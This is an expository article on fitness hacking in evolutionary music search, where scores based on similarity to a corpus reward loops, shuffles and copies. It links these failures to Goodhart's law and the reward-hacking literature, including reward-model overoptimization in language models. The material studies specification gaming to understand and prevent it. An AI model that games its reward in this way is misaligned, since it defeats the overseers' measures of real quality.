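# Fitness hacking in evolutionary search when the score measures similarity to a corpus

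## How evolutionary search works and how similarity becomes a score

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods that repeatedly vary a population of candidates and keep those with the best scores. The best known are genetic algorithms, which vary strings of symbols, and genetic programming, which varies small programs. Each method needs a fitness function, the rule that gives a candidate its score. An engineer who wants a lighter bracket can write that rule down, but nobody can write one for a good tune, picture or story, so designers in these fields often score how closely a candidate resembles a corpus (a collection of existing works) or how many written rules it obeys. Sometimes the search finds candidates that score highly but lack the quality the score was supposed to indicate, which is called fitness hacking.

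### The loop

A computer can store the eight-note melody C D E F G F E D as a list of numbers. In MIDI, the standard code for digital instruments, the list is 60 62 64 65 67 65 64 62, where a difference of 1 is a semitone. A search can vary this list directly, or it can vary something that produces the list, as Sulyok (2015) did in *Evolutionary Music Composition* by evolving programs that write out notes when they run.

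Alfonseca, Cebrián and Ortega (2006), in *Testing Genetic Algorithm Recombination Strategies and the Normalized Compression Distance*, describe a small evolutionary loop. Their program starts with 64 random melodies, scores them and sorts them by score. It deletes the worst 16 and pairs the best 16 at random. Each of the 8 pairs produces two offspring, which replace the deleted melodies, while the parents stay in the population. The program scores the offspring, sorts again, and repeats the process until the best melody reaches a preset goal.

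Offspring differ from their parents because of crossover and mutation. In one-point crossover, the program cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the tails. For example, cutting C D E F G F E D and G G E E D D C C after the fourth note produces the children C D E F D D C C and G G E E G F E D. Mutation then makes a small random change, such as turning the first child's sixth note from D into A, which gives C D E F D A C C. The details vary between systems. In *Algorithmically Flexible Style Composition Through Multi-Objective Fitness Functions*, Murray and Ventura (2012) move a single note up or down. In *Melody Generation using an Interactive Evolutionary Algorithm*, Farzaneh and Mahdian Toroghi (2019) build a child position by position, taking each symbol from one parent or the other at random.

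In these basic forms, neither crossover nor mutation depends on the score. Selection directs the search, so a quality that the fitness function does not reward survives only by chance or because the encoding makes it likely.

Searches differ in how strongly they favour high scores, which is called selection pressure. Alfonseca and colleagues always breed from the top 16. Sulyok used roulette-wheel selection, in which a candidate's chance of becoming a parent grows with its score, so mediocre candidates sometimes breed too. Selection pressure depends on how many candidates the program tries and what share it keeps. At 16 new melodies per generation, a search produces about 16,000 melodies in 1,000 generations, from which the designer may keep one.

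### The fitness bottleneck

A person is the obvious judge of a melody, and in an interactive genetic algorithm a person supplies the scores. The standard example is GenJam, a program by John Biles that improvises jazz solos. While a solo plays, a listener types "g" for good or "b" for bad, and the program raises or lowers the fitness of the measure and phrase being played.

This is slow because the listener must hear each sample in real time before rating it, a problem that Biles and Eign (1995), in *GenJam Populi*, call the fitness bottleneck. Loughran and O'Neill (2020), in *Evolutionary music*, point out that a person can look over many pictures at once but must hear melodies one at a time. At ten seconds each, the 16,000 melodies above would take more than 44 hours of unbroken listening, and people judge less well when they are tired. Biles and Eign tried to speed up the process by giving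 several listeners button boxes so that they could rate the same performance together. They also note that if an algorithm can tell which of two candidates is better, the search can run for hundreds or thousands of generations without a listener.

So designers have a strong reason to use a critic, a program that supplies the score in place of a human judge. It is hard to decide what the critic should compute. Similarity to a corpus is a convenient measure because people have already decided that the works in the corpus are good. Good works of a given style do resemble the corpus, but a work can resemble it without being good, and the search tends to find the easiest ways to increase the resemblance.

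Some evolutionary systems still rely on human judges. In *Fitness in Evolutionary Art and Music*, Johnson (2016) sorted papers in the field, most of them from 2003 to 2012, by the basis of their fitness scores. Human interaction was the basis in 56 papers, fixed aesthetic measures in 41, and a corpus in only 8. The boundaries between these categories are loose, since a designer can also tune an aesthetic measure on a corpus.

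### Five kinds of score

**Likelihood under a model of the corpus.** An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive symbols. To build an n-gram model, a program counts how often each note in the corpus follows each possible context of *n* − 1 notes, and turns the counts into probabilities:

$$p(x_i \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{context}, x_i)}{\text{count}(\text{context})}$$

The score of a melody with *L* notes is then its average log-probability:

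$$S(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{i-n+1}, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose 200 Cs in the corpus are followed by a note, and that note is D in 50 cases. The step from C to D then has probability 0.25 and adds −2 to the sum. Rarer steps lower the score more. A step that never occurs in the corpus would have probability zero, so designers usually set aside a little probability for unseen steps. *N-gram fitness function with a constraint in a musical evolutionary system* (2007) describes critics of this type, which are n-gram models trained on melodies that a person picks.

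Farzaneh and Mahdian Toroghi use a cruder relative, which counts matches and ignores probabilities:

$$F = N_2 + 10N_3 + 100N_4$$

Each $N_k$ counts the runs of *k* symbols in the candidate that occur in the corpus. A melody of eight symbols has seven 2-grams, six 3-grams and five 4-grams, so its maximum score is 7 + 60 + 500 = 567. If all its pairs occur in the corpus but none of its longer runs do, it scores 7. The weights therefore heavily favor candidates that share four-symbol runs with the corpus. A run that occurs once in the corpus counts as much as one that occurs a hundred times.

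**Distance between feature statistics.** Many scores reduce each work to a few summary statistics and compare those. The simplest summary is a histogram. Sulyok counts how many notes take each value *v*, and also how many steps between neighbouring notes have each size:

$$h_x[v] = \#\{n : x_n = v\}, \qquad h_{\Delta x}[v] = \#\{n : x_n - x_{n-1} = v\}$$

For C D E F G F E D the pitch histogram is one C, two Ds, two Es, two Fs and one G. The interval histogram has three steps of +2, two of −2, and one each of +1 and −1. Any reordering of the eight notes has the same pitch histogram, though usually not the same interval histogram. Sulyok's fitness function takes the Pearson correlation between a candidate's histogram *h* and a reference histogram *g* from the corpus, and counts negative values as zero:

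$$r = \frac{\sum_v (h_v - \bar h)(g_v - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_v (h_v - \bar h)^2}\sqrt{\sum_v (g_v - \bar g)^2}}$$

The designer must still choose the reference that each candidate is compared with. Sulyok considers the average of the whole corpus, the closest piece, and a compromise in which an algorithm groups the pieces into clusters and the nearest cluster centre is the reference.

A Zipf score instead compares how often each pitch or interval occurs in a piece, ranked from most common to least common. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the item at rank *r* is proportional to $1/r^a$, which gives a straight line of slope −*a* on log-log axes. One such score is the negative of the gap between the candidate's slope and the corpus's slope. Johnson describes a version by Manaris and colleagues, who used the more flexible Zipf–Mandelbrot form, $f(r) = c/(r+b)^a$, and tuned its parameters so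 that a chosen corpus scored highly.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two whole distributions. If *P* holds the frequencies of patterns in the corpus and *Q* their frequencies in the candidate, then

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and grows as they diverge. It is also asymmetric. $D(P\|Q)$ penalizes a candidate for leaving out patterns that are common in the corpus. $D(Q\|P)$ penalizes it for including patterns that are rare there, and is more lenient when a candidate repeats a few common patterns. Lucas and Volz (2019), in *Tile Pattern KL-Divergence for Analysing and Evolving Game Levels*, apply the measure to video-game levels, with small blocks of tiles as the patterns.

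Summary statistics can retain some information about order. *A Functional Taxonomy of Music Generation Systems* (2018) describes a method by Davismoon and Eccles that builds a table of note-to-note transition probabilities from each candidate and minimises the Euclidean distance between that table and the corpus's table.

**Distance to the nearest work.** Here the program compares the candidate with individual works and keeps the smallest distance:

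$$S(x) = -\min_{w \in \text{corpus}} d(x, w)$$

One choice for *d* is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. A program finds it by filling in a table, where $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first *i* notes of one melody and the first *j* notes of the other:

$$D(i,j) = \min\{D(i{-}1,j)+1,\; D(i,j{-}1)+1,\; D(i{-}1,j{-}1)+[x_i \neq y_j]\}$$

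The table starts from $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. The bracket is 1 if the two notes differ and 0 if they agree. The mutated melody C D E F D A C C is at distance 1 from C D E F D D C C.

Another choice is the normalised compression distance, which Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005), in *Clustering by compression*, define with the help of an ordinary file compressor. Write $Z(x)$ for the compressed size of file *x*, and $Z(xy)$ for the compressed size of the two files joined end to end:

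$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{Z(xy) - \min\{Z(x), Z(y)\}}{\max\{Z(x), Z(y)\}}$$

If *x* and *y* share material, the compressor can describe part of one by pointing back to the other, so the two files take less space compressed together than separately. If they compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 together, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. If they had nothing in common, they would take 220 bytes together and the distance would be 1. A file and its exact copy have a distance near 0. The method is appealing because it needs no musical knowledge, but Cilibrasi and Vitányi warn that the feature that most affects the result may not be the one people had in mind. They thought this problem was uncommon in their own data.

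Alfonseca and colleagues add up a melody's distances to all their guide pieces and use the inverse of the sum as the fitness, $f(x) = 1/\sum_i \text{NCD}(x, w_i)$. Using the sum favours melodies that have something in common with every guide, whereas using the minimum distance would favour melodies close to any one guide. With a single guide piece, the sum and the minimum are the same, and an exact copy is close to the best possible answer.

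A designer who cannot specify which features matter can train a neural network to produce the score. Farzaneh and Mahdian Toroghi first evolve melodies with the match-counting formula above and save both the good and the bad ones. Listeners rate these from 0 to 100. They then train a recurrent network, which processes each melody forwards and backwards, to predict the average rating by minimising squared error. A new search maximises the predicted rating. The network estimates listeners' taste and measures resemblance to the corpus only indirectly, through the melodies it was trained on.

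Embedding similarity puts the corpus back in. A network converts each work into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that works it treats as alike get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the candidate's vector *u* and a corpus vector *v*, averaged over the corpus or taken for the closest work:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

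In both cases, training produces the scoring rule, and a designer cannot read it directly the way they could a histogram.

**A list of rules.** A rule-based score counts how many written rules or checks a candidate satisfies, often with weights:

$$S(x) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x), \qquad r_k(x) \in \{0,1\}$$

Textbook harmony suits rule-based scoring because teachers wrote its rules down long ago. Biles (2004) notes in *Evolutionary Music Tutorial* that fitness in four-part harmonisation is usually the number of constraints a candidate breaks, which the search minimises.

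Rules can also come in degrees. Murray and Ventura measure features on a scale from 0 to 1, set a target *t* for each, and convert the measured value *e* into

$$1 - \frac{(e-t)^2}{(x_t-t)^2}$$

where $x_t$ is whichever end of the scale lies farther from the target. The result is 1 on target and 0 at that far end. One of their examples asks for 90 per cent of notes in G major. In C D E F G F E D six notes of eight belong to that key, so *e* is 0.75 and the melody earns about 0.97 for this feature. A weighted sum over all the features gives the fitness.

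### Proxies, hacking and plain failure

All five scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the quality the designer wants. A degenerate output is one that scores high but lacks that quality, such as an endless loop, a shuffle, a copy or noise. Fitness hacking is raising the score without raising the quality. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, calls this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards. Lehman's example is a cleaning robot whose fitness is the number of messes it cleans up, so it does best by making new messes. Fitness hacking doesn't require the program to intend anything, because selection keeps whatever scores well.

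Fitness hacking can exploit either the intended score or a fault in the program that computes it. Suppose the rules say that a melody must stay in C major, avoid large leaps and end on C. Eight Cs in a row satisfy all three rules. The program has applied the rules correctly, so the problem is what they measure. Now suppose that the program that computes the histogram correlation receives an empty melody, divides zero by zero and, because of a coding error, records the result as a perfect match. The formula does not produce that score. This is an evaluator exploit, which is fitness hacking that uses a fault in the scoring program. A useful test is whether a flawless implementation of the intended score would still rate the output highly, in which case debugging will not help.

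With a trained critic, it is harder to distinguish a weakness of the measure from a fault in the code, because nobody wrote down the function that the network should have learned. The network may wrongly give noise a high rating even if its code is correct. It seems cleaner to treat such errors as weaknesses of the measure, and to keep "evaluator exploit" for faults in the code around it.

A dull melody does not by itself show that the score is flawed, because a weak search can produce one even with a good score. Lehman notes that even the correct objective may have many local optima, which are candidates that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. The search can end on one of these if the population is too small or the run stops too early.

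A poor result may also come from the representation. Loughran and O'Neill stress that the encoding and the operators together define the space a search can explore. The system of Alfonseca and colleagues, for example, evolves only pitches and takes note lengths from the guide pieces, so the search cannot improve a dull rhythm.

Telling these cases apart requires both the score and a held-out check, which is a judgement of quality that played no part in the search. It also helps to score real works with the same fitness function, as Sulyok did with the corpus pieces. If good human melodies score higher than the dull evolved one, the search has probably failed to reach the best-scoring melodies, and the score may be fine. If the dull melody scores higher than melodies that listeners clearly prefer, the score has ranked them wrongly, and a stronger search would probably make the results worse.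 If the encoding cannot express the human melodies at all, the designer should examine the encoding first.

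## Why the highest-scoring output is often a bad one

The best-scoring output can be poor even when the search is strong, the encoding is adequate and the code has no bugs. For most of the scores described above, the formula determines what kind of poor output will result, so a designer can predict it before running the search.

### Likelihood favours loops

Suppose a source prints strings of 100 letters, each independently A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most probable string is 100 As, with probability $0.6^{100} = 2^{-73.7}$. Each string with the expected mix of 60 As and 40 Bs has probability $0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40} = 2^{-97.1}$, so the all-A string is about 11 million times likelier than any one of them. But the all-A string appears less than once in $10^{22}$ strings on average, while about one string in twelve has exactly 60 As, because there are about $1.4 \times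 10^{28}$ different strings with that mix.

Information theorists call a string typical if its log-probability per letter is close to the source's average, which here is −0.97 bits. Sampling from the source nearly always produces typical strings, but searching for the highest likelihood produces the all-A string, because the search compares individual strings without accounting for how many there are of each kind.

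A melody needs a slightly richer model. The table below is a first-order Markov model (an n-gram model with *n* = 2). Each row gives the probabilities of the next note.

| Current note | Next is C | Next is D | Next is E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The most likely step is from D to C, but no melody can take it twice in a row, because it ends on C. Two consecutive steps have a joint probability of at most 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and only a melody that alternates between C and D maintains this throughout. The highest-scoring long melody is therefore the trill C D C D C D, which averages −0.63 bits per step. Melodies sampled from the same model average −1.29 bits per step, and about 18 per cent of their notes are E, which never occurs in the trill. At 32 notes, the trill is already about a million times more likely than a typical sampled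 melody.

When a score is based on pairs of notes, the best long melody repeats a short loop, whatever the corpus, apart from ties and a few notes at either end. The average log-probability of a long melody is a weighted sum of how often it takes each possible step from one note to the next. The achievable sets of step frequencies form a many-sided solid whose corners are the simple loops, which visit no note twice before they close. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner, so a simple loop gets the highest score. If the score uses longer contexts, the loop can be longer.

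Herremans, Weisser and colleagues (2015), in *Generating structured music for bagana using quality metrics based on Markov models*, found such loops when generating music from a model of 37 pieces for the bagana, an Ethiopian lyre. Their search, which improves a single melody by small changes, maximised likelihood and produced music that oscillated between A and C and between D and F. This is predictable from their transition table, where the round trip from D to F and back has probability 0.694 × 0.330, or 0.23, and the one from A to C and back has probability 0.20. These are the two most probable round trips between any pair of notes. They also report that Lo and Lucas, who ran a genetic algorithm with a likelihood score, found its melodies uninteresting because they alternated between two notes.

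Raising *n* replaces the loop with copying. When each context occurs only once in the corpus, the note that follows it has probability 1, so a passage copied from the corpus gets an average log-probability of 0, the maximum. *A Functional Taxonomy of Music Generation Systems* (Herremans et al.) quotes Moorer's 1972 observation that high-order models return fragments of the input and sometimes whole pieces. It also describes a system that, for this reason, limits how long a run it can share with its source.

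Under Farzaneh and Mahdian Toroghi's match-counting formula, an eight-note passage copied from the corpus gets the maximum score of 567 points. Eight Cs get the same score if four Cs in a row occur anywhere in the corpus.

### Shuffles, copies and critics off their ground

With a likelihood score, the peak is in the wrong place. With feature statistics there is often no peak at all, only a vast plateau. Take a melody of 32 notes with 16 Cs, 8 Es and 8 Gs. The number of ways to order them is

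$$\frac{32!}{16!\,8!\,8!} \approx 7.7 \times 10^{12}$$

All 7.7 trillion orderings have the same pitch histogram, so they all get the same score. A search that reaches one of them gains nothing by moving to another, and nearly all of them are shuffled notes rather than good tunes. Even if a billion were good tunes, a search that stopped on an ordering at random would have about a 1 in 7,700 chance of finding one.

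Statistics about order shrink the plateau but don't remove it. Suppose a melody consists of eight different passages, each running from one C to the next. The passages can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, all with the same table of note-to-note transitions, so matching that table doesn't constrain where the melody's opening, climax and ending fall.

These milder shuffles don't always sound bad. Herremans and colleagues also ran their search using the distance between transition tables as the score. A co-author who specializes in the bagana judged one result very good and the other interesting, though with an odd transition. However, the program took the pattern of repeated sections from an existing piece, which supplied the large-scale structure that a transition table leaves out.

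For distance to the nearest work, the derivation takes one line. No distance is below zero, and a copy has distance zero, so a copy is optimal. Adding a second reference work and summing the distances, as Alfonseca and colleagues do with their guide pieces, doesn't remove the problem. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as edit distance does,

$$d(x,a) + d(x,b) \geq d(a,b)$$

and a copy of *a* reaches this minimum exactly, since its distance to itself is zero and its distance to *b* is $d(a,b)$. Blends of the two works may tie with the copy, but they cannot beat it. With three or more guides, a compromise can win outright.

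A trained critic is harder to predict. Functions that agree on the training melodies have the same training error even if they differ elsewhere, so the score of a very different melody depends on accidents of the architecture and the training run. Suppose training melodies with zero, one, two and three large leaps have average ratings of 40, 50, 60 and 70 out of 100. A straight line fits these averages perfectly, and it gives an eight-note melody with seven large leaps a rating of 110. Listeners might well hate that melody, but they never rated any like it, so the training data do not keep its predicted rating down. A search that maximises the predicted rating will therefore move towards such melodies.

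Rule lists, like histograms, produce plateaus, because every candidate that satisfies all the rules ties for first place. The eight Cs from the last section satisfy them all and are easier to find than most of the other tied candidates.

### What selection pressure does

These derivations concern the best output, but a real search tries a limited number of candidates and may never reach it. In a simple model of what happens along the way, the score is quality plus error, $S = Q + E$, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. We measure everything in standard deviations of quality.

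If a designer could pick the best of 1,000 random candidates by quality, the winner's quality would average 3.24. The designer sees only the score, which has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Quality and error contribute equally to the score's variance and, on average, to the winning score, so the winner's expected quality is 2.29.

So the winner is worse than its score suggests and worse than the best candidate available, but still far better than average. Stronger selection also improves it. If we treat the 16,000 melodies of a long run as independent draws, the winner's expected quality rises to about 2.8. If this were the only effect, designers would get less quality than the scores promised, but selecting by score would never do harm.

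Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Let *a* be the variance of quality, *b* the variance of error and *c* their covariance. They prove that, when *a* exceeds *b*, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a high threshold *m* approaches

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

With *a* = *b* and *c* = 0, the fraction would be one half, as in the example above. This case is called benign. Among the very top candidates, the correlation between score and quality approaches zero, but expected quality keeps rising as the threshold rises.

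The numerator, $a + c$, is the covariance between quality and score. If quality and error are jointly normal, a higher score can go with lower quality only if quality and score were negatively correlated from the start, and a designer who checked a few hundred random candidates would notice that. A score that works well at first and fails later therefore needs another explanation.

One possible cause is rare, huge scoring errors, which occur when the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose quality is normally distributed, but the error exceeds *x* with probability $1/x^2$ for every *x* above 1. Among 1,000 such errors, the largest is typically about 38 and the second largest about 24. Candidates differ in quality by only a few units, so quality has almost no influence on which one wins. The winner's expected quality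 is about 0.3 for the best of 100, 0.08 for the best of 1,000 and 0.003 for the best of a million. Beyond a small number of candidates, generating more makes the winner worse, until it is no better than a random pick.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound. The outcome therefore depends on the tail of the error, which a designer rarely knows. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are critics trained on human preferences between texts. The larger critic's scores looked roughly normal on text written by a language model. On strings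 of random tokens, the smaller critic's scores also looked roughly normal, but the larger critic's were ambiguous.

Selecting for higher scores can also make the output worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak effect, where pushing the score further is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which large errors tend to occur in low-quality candidates. Expected quality shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{k-1}$, where *m* is the score threshold and a larger *k* means a lighter tail for the error. With *k* = 3, doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to a quarter. Oddly, a lighter tail makes quality fall faster in this example, because of how they tied error to quality.

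These theorems only partly fit tunes. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case, and a histogram correlation is bounded because it cannot exceed 1. But a tune of eight Cs can still get the maximum score. The assumption that error is independent of quality is weaker here. The trill is likely because it repeats the most common steps, and it is dull for the same reason, so its error and its lack of quality have a common cause. The heavy-tail theorem better fits a critic that occasionally gives an odd candidate an enormous score.

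### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Writers on proxies call the general problem Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four effects and mentions evolutionary selection as one form of the pressure that produces them.

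The gap between 3.24 and 2.29 in the example above is due to regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. Only an exact measure avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since one can apply Bayes' rule, which in the example means halving each score to estimate quality. The designer then knows how much quality to expect, but the ranking doesn't change, so the same candidate wins.

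In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the candidates into a region where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. One cause is a model too simple for the whole range, like the straight line fitted to melodies with few leaps. Another is that the relationship really does change beyond some point. A little repetition makes a tune memorable, and corpus statistics reward it, but a tune so repetitive that it becomes a trill loses that benefit. *Embedded Agency* stresses that this kind of failure may come with little or no warning, because the designer's earlier checks were all in the ordinary range.

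Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a trained critic may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better. A musical equivalent would be the long final note. In a corpus, it closes a phrase that the composer has prepared. A mutation can put a long note at the end of an aimless melody, which raises the score even though the melody has no phrase for the note to close.

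Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals, such as a pupil who games a test. A plain evolutionary search has no such agent, although an evolved program that exploits a bug in its evaluator can look like the work of one.

These categories overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant say the effects often occur together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of an earlier version, objects that the original law does not seem to be about the regressional kind, and that any definition that includes it is very broad. This objection seems right for fitness hacking. Ordinary regression makes the winner less good than hoped, while the loops and shuffles derived above are mostly extremal or causal effects, which can make the winner worse than an average candidate.

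### When can a score be hacked at all?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition for reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J* is the total reward that it earns on average. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if two policies π and π′ exist that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

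One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a plan that scores higher than another on the proxy never earns fewer total points. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

If policies may act at random, almost no proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof is easiest to follow for policies that can toss a coin once at the start. Suppose the proxy is unhackable, and mix the best policy with the worst, playing the best with probability λ. Every other policy π has the same true reward as the mixture at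 some λ, say 0.4, and the same proxy reward as the mixture at some λ, say 0.6. The mixture at λ = 0.5 then has a higher true reward than π but a lower proxy reward, which contradicts the assumption. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It does not apply to a search that returns one melody from a finite set. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but such a proxy may still be hard to find. A histogram score, for example, is hackable if even one good melody deviates slightly from the corpus histogram, because some shuffle matches the histogram better.

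Skalse and colleagues suggest that hackability may be too strict a test. It counts any reversed pair of policies, including pairs that no search would ever visit, and they state that a hackable proxy is far from certain to produce hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues start from ordinary behaviour instead. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and optimising the proxy can break that correlation. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition, hacking is possible if the policy that maximises the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. This test is more useful for evolved music. If the reference is a melody sampled from the corpus model, the test is whether the winner of the search is worse than a melody the designer could have had without searching, and the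 trill very likely is.

### Why quality can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of scores that help at first and harm later. In a toy example of the same logic, a search starts from silence and writes a piece of at most ten bars, with *u* bars of new material and *v* bars of a stock phrase, so that $u + v \leq 10$. The true quality is $2u + v$ and the score is $u + 2v$. Both are higher for any music than for silence, but a bar of new material adds more to the quality, while a bar of the stock phrase adds more to the score.

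The search moves in the direction that raises the score fastest, adding two bars of the stock phrase for each new bar. Quality rises with the score until the piece is full, at about 3.3 new bars and 6.7 stock bars, where the score is 16.7 and quality is 13.3. After that, the score can rise only if stock bars replace new ones. The search keeps replacing them until all ten bars hold the stock phrase, which raises the score to 20 and lowers quality to 10.

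In the general version, each policy is represented by a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points fill a many-sided solid, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the true reward and the proxy point less than 90 degrees apart and the search starts inside the solid, climbing the proxy improves both at first. Each time the path hits a face, it must turn, and the true reward may then start to fall. This is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is larger or the climb is longer.

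Karwowski and colleagues tested the account on small simulated worlds with randomly drawn pairs of rewards. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. They also derived a stopping rule from the geometry, but using it requires an upper bound on the angle.

The argument assumes that rewards are linear in step frequencies and that the search roughly follows the steepest path. Log-likelihood under a Markov model is a weighted sum of step frequencies, so its best long output sits at a corner. Musical quality is surely not linear in anything so simple, and an evolutionary search with crossover follows the steepest path less closely than the argument assumes. The argument explains how quality can start to fall as the score rises, but not where this happens for any real score.

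### What language models showed about likelihood

Language researchers have tested likelihood maximisation far more thoroughly than musicians have. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) examined what a neural translation system would produce if its search always found the most probable translation. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so their program could abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability fell below that of the best complete one found so far. This made an exact search feasible.

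For 51.8 per cent of 2,169 English sentences, a translation model's most probable German translation was empty. The most probable translations for the whole set scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The usual approximate search, which keeps only the ten best partial translations at each step, scored 30.3, although it missed the most probable translation for more than half the sentences.

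Empty translations score highest because this score is a sum of negative terms, and an empty translation has hardly any. The melody score in the last section divides by length, which removes that advantage. Stahlberg and Byrne also tried dividing by length on a subset of the sentences. Exact search then scored 36.4, close to the 37.0 of approximate search without the division. Dividing by length is a simple fix for empty translations, but it still did not make the most probable output the best.

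Longer free-form text typically fails by becoming repetitive, as the Markov example suggests. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues found that likelihood-maximising search produced bland text that fell into loops. They got better, though less probable, text by sampling each word at random from the likelier options. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) reports that a method that shifted probability towards already likely sequences made text less coherent and more repetitive. The paper also notes that language models often give repetitive sequences considerable probability.

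Likelihood can still be informative. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that held length fixed, in which human ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell. Eikema and Aziz argue that the problem is searching for the single most probable output, and not necessarily the model. Translations sampled from their models resembled human ones in length and word statistics, while translations found by the usual search differed in both. On sentences held back from training, 1,000 samples covered on average between 16 and 58 per cent of the total probability, depending on the language pair. They argue that the most probable translation is essentially arbitrary when probability is spread over so many translations.

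*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but asks what makes the most probable outputs bad. That is a fair question, because the most probable output is consistently biased towards whatever is short, common or repeated, and calling it "arbitrary" understates the problem. The all-A string and the trill also hold almost no probability, yet anyone can predict them from the model.

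Meister and colleagues quantified the turning point in 2022. They found that quality peaks when the information in a text is close to the average for human writing, according to *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024). In the three-note example, the target would be 1.29 bits per note rather than the trill's 0.63. Herremans and colleagues had already tried such a target for the bagana, with mixed results. The expert found one melody interesting and the other hard to sing with. But a typical likelihood is a weak requirement. Sixty As followed by forty Bs are exactly as probable as any well-mixed string with the same counts, so the target rules out the all-A string but still allows many odd ones.

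*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) used log-probability thresholds to separate correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and common-sense questions. Accuracy improved as the threshold rose to −2.5, levelled off up to −1.0 and then dropped. The paper also concludes that probability works better as a filter for bad outputs than as a target to maximise. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a very high threshold rejects most correct answers along with the wrong ones, so accuracy would fall even if the most probable answers were excellent.

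Perplexity measures a model's surprise, and low perplexity means high average likelihood. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a wide class of current language models, if a model can copy some endlessly long string of bits with complete confidence, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity approaches zero. This can happen because averaging dilutes a single error. If a model gives the correct last bit a probability of only 0.001, the surprise at that position is about 10 bits, which averages to 0.01 bits per position over 1,000 positions. A melody with one ruinous note could have a high average likelihood for the same reason. The theorem concerns evaluating models, not searching for outputs, but a search that maximises an average can exploit the same weakness.

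Repetition still occurs in newer systems. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found repeated phrases in the degenerate text of several recent model families, including stock conversational closings from GPT-OSS and Chinese phrases from Qwen. This text was generated under open-ended conditions, not in a test of maximising likelihood.

### Why the same score works for code-breaking

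Maximising an n-gram score sometimes produces good output. Code-breakers use it to solve simple substitution ciphers, in which the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. A program can try different keys, score each decryption by its likelihood under an n-gram model of English, and keep the keys that score best. Given enough text, the highest-scoring decryption is normally the original message.

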